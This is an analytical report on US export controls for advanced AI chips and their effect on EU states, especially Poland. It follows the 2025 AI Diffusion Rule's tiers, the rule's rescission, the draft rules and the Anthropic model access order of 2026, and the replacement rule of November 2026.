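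The free movement of goods also weakens the explanation. No customs officer checks lorries on the bridge from Frankfurt an der Oder to Słubice, so a smuggler who thought Polish export checks were lax could have bought chips in Germany and driven them across. BIS would have had only the buyer's signed promise and the threat of US penalties to prevent this, and both would have worked equally well, or badly, with a single tier for the whole EU. Poor enforcement in Poland also cannot explain why a Polish company needed a licence for chips in Germany, where German officials enforce the rules.

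Another possible reason was Chinese telecoms equipment. Krzysztof Szczucki had suggested in the Sejm that Poland was in Tier 2 because it had no law on high-risk suppliers. But Romania was also in Tier 2, even though it adopted a law in 2021 that effectively kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. Germany was in Tier 1, and it had only reached an agreement with its network operators, in July 2024, to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

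The Europeans asked the United States to explain the tiers. On 19 February, Leopoldo Rubinacci told the European Parliament's trade committee that the United States "has simply not given us an explanation for their choice", according to Agence Europe. In a March interview with Reuters, which Froggyweb reproduces in part, Standerski similarly said the outgoing administration had been "unable to provide us with a specific reason" for putting Poland in Tier 2.

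It is also unclear whether the US consulted Poland before announcing the rule. The White House said the rule followed ten months of engagement with, among others, "foreign allies and partners". In his reply of 9 March, Standerski wrote that his ministry had no information that anyone had consulted Poland.

US officials may have had unpublished reasons for the list, such as intelligence about particular companies or ports that they did not want to share, or judgements about allies that they preferred not to put in writing. Still, the rule's preamble cites a 2018 law requiring export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and the country list was hardly transparent. The secrecy also weakened the argument about leverage. G42 could decide whether to do what Washington wanted because it knew what that was, whereas Poland did not know what it was supposed to fix. The regulation offered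 governments a way to double their allocation but set out no procedure for joining Tier 1.

### Would allies have turned to other suppliers?

Opponents also warned that the limits might push affected countries toward Chinese suppliers. Experts quoted in *Rzeczpospolita* made this argument, and Nvidia and Oracle made it in Washington on a much larger scale. The Carnegie Endowment took the argument seriously, although it noted that both companies stood to lose sales.

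In early 2025 there was a strong reply to the argument that the rule would push countries towards Chinese chips. Biden officials saw no evidence that China could export large numbers of AI chips. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were stockpiling and smuggling Western chips because they could not get enough at home. CSIS, which was much more critical of the rule, agreed that Huawei was one or two generations behind and could not replace Nvidia soon. Carnegie added that the American advantage might shrink once China could make advanced chips at scale.

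Poland was an especially unlikely customer for Huawei. It was trying to move its technology supply chain away from China, according to GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*. Buying Chinese AI chips would also have disqualified a Polish company from validated end user status, which was the best way around the cap.

CSIS thought a slower drift was more likely. Tier 2 countries might together develop a less advanced set of chips and software that was good enough for most purposes and did not depend on American goodwill. They might also favour open models, since the rule did not control published weights, and CSIS expected Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to gain most from that. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND study (Giambertoni, 2026), called European scepticism about depending on the United States "neither irrational nor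 hostile".

Even a European government determined to become independent of American chips would have had to keep buying them for years. Philippe Notton of SiPearl told Science|Business that a European GPU would need far more investment. He also said researchers would stay with Nvidia as long as they wrote their programs in CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips.

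## Why was the rule withdrawn, and what replaced it?

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after months of pressure from American chip and cloud companies, Republican senators and foreign governments. It also wanted to negotiate access to chips with one government at a time. The European protest probably helped, but nothing in the public record shows that it was decisive. A formal replacement followed eighteen months later, in November 2026, and left all 27 EU states off its list of restricted countries.

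### The announcement of 13 May 2025

The US Commerce Department announced the rescission two days before companies had to comply. Its main reasons, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), were that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with paperwork, and that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

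BIS did not formally repeal the rule that day, but said it planned to publish a regulation doing so and would issue a replacement later. It did not say what the replacement would contain. It also published guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models, and on how companies could avoid supplying smugglers. The administration was dropping limits on friendly countries while keeping up pressure on China.

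The European Commission welcomed the decision. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, repeated the American phrase about second-tier status almost word for word, according to AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*. He then made the same argument that Virkkunen and Šefčovič had made in January, that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Virkkunen was visiting the United States that week and was due to meet Nvidia, according to Fakti's *Big win for Europe! US lifts restrictions on AI chip exports* (2025).

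The Polish embassy in Washington thanked the Trump administration and called Poland a trusted ally. Radosław Sikorski, the foreign minister, was pleased but played down the affair. According to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*, he called it "a storm in a teacup" and said that Poland's quota had been five times what it needed. (He thought the quota covered two years, but it covered three.) He said the government had been annoyed that there were "some categories and groups". This was a notable concession, because other Polish officials had spent four months warning of damage to investment and research.

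### How much did the protest contribute?

Poland was five days from a presidential election, and its politicians disagreed about who deserved credit for the change. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, said government representatives had been pressing for it for months, according to Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025). Karol Nawrocki, the candidate backed by the opposition Law and Justice party, had met Trump in the Oval Office in early May. He said he had urged senior White House officials and congressional leaders to reverse the rule.

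In a Washington Times (2025) opinion article, Filip Styczynski gave Nawrocki all the credit. Styczynski relied on a remark, reported by the conservative Polish broadcaster TV Republika, in which National Security Council spokesman James Hewitt said that Nawrocki "conveyed the urgent need to repeal these regulations". The remark supports Nawrocki's claim that he raised the subject but does not show that he changed anyone's mind.

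Nawrocki's claim is unlikely to be true, because he arrived in Washington on 1 May, after Reuters had reported that Trump officials were considering abolishing the tiers. Taipei Times (2025) reprinted the Reuters article on 30 April. Marek Wałkuski, Polish Radio's Washington correspondent, rejected the claim for the same reason. Styczynski also cited unnamed White House sources who saw no evidence of lobbying by the Polish government, which is hard to reconcile with its meetings with American officials from January onwards. Sikorski said he had discussed the chips with Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and was glad that Rubio had "taken our arguments into account". But the government's evidence, like Nawrocki's, shows only that conversations took place, not what effect they had.

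The best evidence that the protest mattered is the announcement itself, which cited the "second-tier status" that the allies had complained about. But when news of the planned repeal leaked on 7 May, a BIS spokesperson did not mention this complaint, saying only that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic, and would stymie American innovation", according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). Diplomacy may have been a reason all along, with no room for it in a two-sentence comment, or officials may have added it later to make a concession to industry look like a courtesy to allies.

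American companies had asked for more than the Europeans had. Nvidia wanted the whole rule repealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025), and its shares rose 3.1 per cent on the news that Trump planned to rescind it. Oracle was planning a data centre expansion in Malaysia that would have far exceeded the rule's limits. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing the week before the announcement that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. Microsoft opposed the country limits even though it could have applied for universal validated end user status, and so might have gained customers in Tier 2 countries whose own companies could not apply.

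Seven Republican senators asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to withdraw the rule. They warned that Tier 2 buyers would turn to China's "unregulated cheap substitutes". Their concern about American market share would have applied to Brazil or India as much as to Poland.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were also lobbying hard, Axios reported. They had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so a return to the old rules would not have removed that requirement. They wanted better terms from the new administration and had a lot to offer in return. The Emirates had pledged to invest up to $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which Bloomberg Law said shifted the discussion in their favour. Trump began a tour of the Gulf on 13 May, the day the withdrawal was announced.

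The administration's plans also suggest that equal treatment of EU countries was not its main concern. According to the Reuters report in Taipei Times, officials were considering replacing the tiers with a worldwide licensing system and agreements with individual governments. Lutnick had said in March that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks. One source said the limit for the small-order exception might fall from about 1,700 H100s to 500. Worldwide licensing would have ended the division of the EU by requiring licences for Germany and France as well.

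The administration had an easier way to satisfy its allies than withdrawing the rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recommended keeping the tiers but adding Poland, Portugal, the rest of the EU, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group. It argued that these countries posed little risk of smuggling and were important markets for American cloud companies. It also recommended that Washington tell other countries they could earn a place in the top group. This was close to what the Commission, the Polish government and DIGITALEUROPE requested. The administration instead withdrew the rule, as Nvidia had requested, and the news came out before DIGITALEUROPE had submitted its comment.

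The new administration already disliked the rule, so the European protest seems to have been one more complaint against it. The administration would probably have withdrawn the rule without that protest.

### Deals in place of tiers

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI. The plan behind it covered complete packages as well as chips, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2025). Fudan University describes the resulting American AI Exports Program as an effort to strengthen US leadership by getting other countries to install American technology at every level, from hardware up.

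In a joint statement on trade with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with the American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to facilitate the chip exports once those requirements were in place.

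The CSIS estimate for Poland implies a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, $40 billion would buy 1.6 million of them, nearly twice the combined basic allocation of all seventeen Tier 2 states under the old rule. But the statement was a nonbinding political declaration and set no deadline for the chip purchases. The security pledge resembled the assurances that the Biden administration had wanted from Tier 2 governments. This time the EU made the pledge as a bloc, which put Germany and Poland in the same position.

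The wider trade deal soon came under strain. In March 2026 the United States opened an investigation into 16 economies, including the EU, under Section 301, a trade law that can lead to tariffs. The Commission promised to respond "firmly and proportionately" to any breach of the deal, according to Xinhua's *EU says will 'respond firmly' to any breach of EU-US trade agreement* (2026).

That same month, the press learned of an American draft that would have restricted chip sales to the whole EU. It would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw a document setting out how the conditions would rise with the size of the installation:

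- **Fewer than 1,000 chips:** even these might need a licence. To avoid one, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to use software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster.
- **Up to 100,000:** the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the United States.
- **Up to 200,000:** American export control officials might also visit the site.
- **200,000 or more:** the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

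Reuters named no EU state, but described the draft as the first attempt since the Biden rule to regulate chip sales to allies and partners. A company wanting 5,000 chips for a site near Warsaw or Frankfurt would have needed its government's help. The draft would have met the European demand for equal treatment, but it would have made access worse for everyone in the EU, especially the ten states that had been in Tier 1.

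Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion. But he thought a worldwide requirement was too broad, and he suspected the administration wanted it for bargaining with allies. The Commerce Department confirmed it was discussing new rules and cited its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as the model. It denied any similarity to Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework.

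The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for comment. An unnamed official said all the reported discussions had been preliminary. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine American dominance in AI with national security, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models

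Three months later, the United States cut Europeans off from AI models instead of chips. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

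The order came at a particularly bad time for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which is very good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that the EU had negotiated access for ENISA earlier in June. The EU had not been able to make much use of the agreement before the order was issued.

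The Commission responded much as it had in January 2025, saying that the controls should not be discriminatory (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Virkkunen repeated her point about economic opportunity (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). But the single-market argument did not apply this time, because the June order favoured Americans and excluded Germans and Poles alike, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had favoured Germans over Poles.

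EU officials raised the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by mid-July, after Anthropic had worked to address the government's concerns. White does not mention European pressure as a reason. At a European Parliament hearing on 14 July, the Dutch MEP Dirk Gotink said the order had shown that the transatlantic partnership was "not as solid as we always expected".

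### An unenforced rule

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the US export regulations throughout this period. BIS had promised not to enforce the rule's new requirements but had not restored the text that the rule had replaced. This caused a problem for the original headquarters test, the 2023 licence requirement for companies tied to Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

Until January 2025, a separate section of the regulations required a licence to export the most powerful chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. That month BIS moved this requirement into the new worldwide licence requirement, which it said four months later it would not enforce. An exporter could reasonably wonder whether sending H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Portugal still required a licence, since the only provision requiring one was now part of the rule BIS was not enforcing.

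The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026. The subsidiary did need a licence, because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The promise not to enforce applied only to buyers without owners like the subsidiary's. BIS added that genuine data centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations did not have to stop using chips they already had. Polish-owned companies could still buy chips without a licence.

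### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This was also an interim final rule, so it took effect at once. It ended the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

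The new rule restores the licence requirements for the country groups that BIS had controlled before 2025. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Trump officials had already been planning limits on Malaysia and Thailand before they dropped the tiers. The licence requirement does not apply to chips for American companies or their subsidiaries in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the transactions.

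A second control, on remote access, does apply in the EU. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies covered by the 2023 headquarters test. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. An operator in Warsaw could therefore rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, but not 1,000. If it ran linked sites in Warsaw and Frankfurt, it would have to add their computing power together. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

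Otherwise, EU buyers are in the same position as in 2024. A Polish company can order 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Poland or Germany without a licence, and no national cap applies. A German distributor can send chips to Poznań without a US licence, but needs one to send them to Kuala Lumpur.

The AI Diffusion Rule placed limits on every country that BIS had not named as a favoured partner, while the new rule limits only countries that BIS has put in a controlled group or named as a diversion risk. This is much closer to the Polish view that a loyal ally should not have to prove itself. It is also easier to defend inside the EU, because Washington no longer has to explain why Germany is a favoured partner and Poland is not.

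However, the new approach gives BIS considerable freedom. The commerce secretary can add any country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. American partners can be listed too, as Singapore was. The secretary could in principle add one EU state but not the other 26, which would bring back the border inside the single market.

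How likely that is depends largely on where smugglers go next. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America, and lead to further controls. Brazil is now on the list. Carnegie considered the EU a low risk, but a member state that became a transit point could lose its unrestricted access much faster than under a system that required a new regulation each time.

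The new rule also treats European companies less well than American ones when they operate outside Europe. If a French or Polish cloud company wants to build a data centre in São Paulo, it needs a licence for the chips, while an American competitor only needs its supplier to report them. Companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027.
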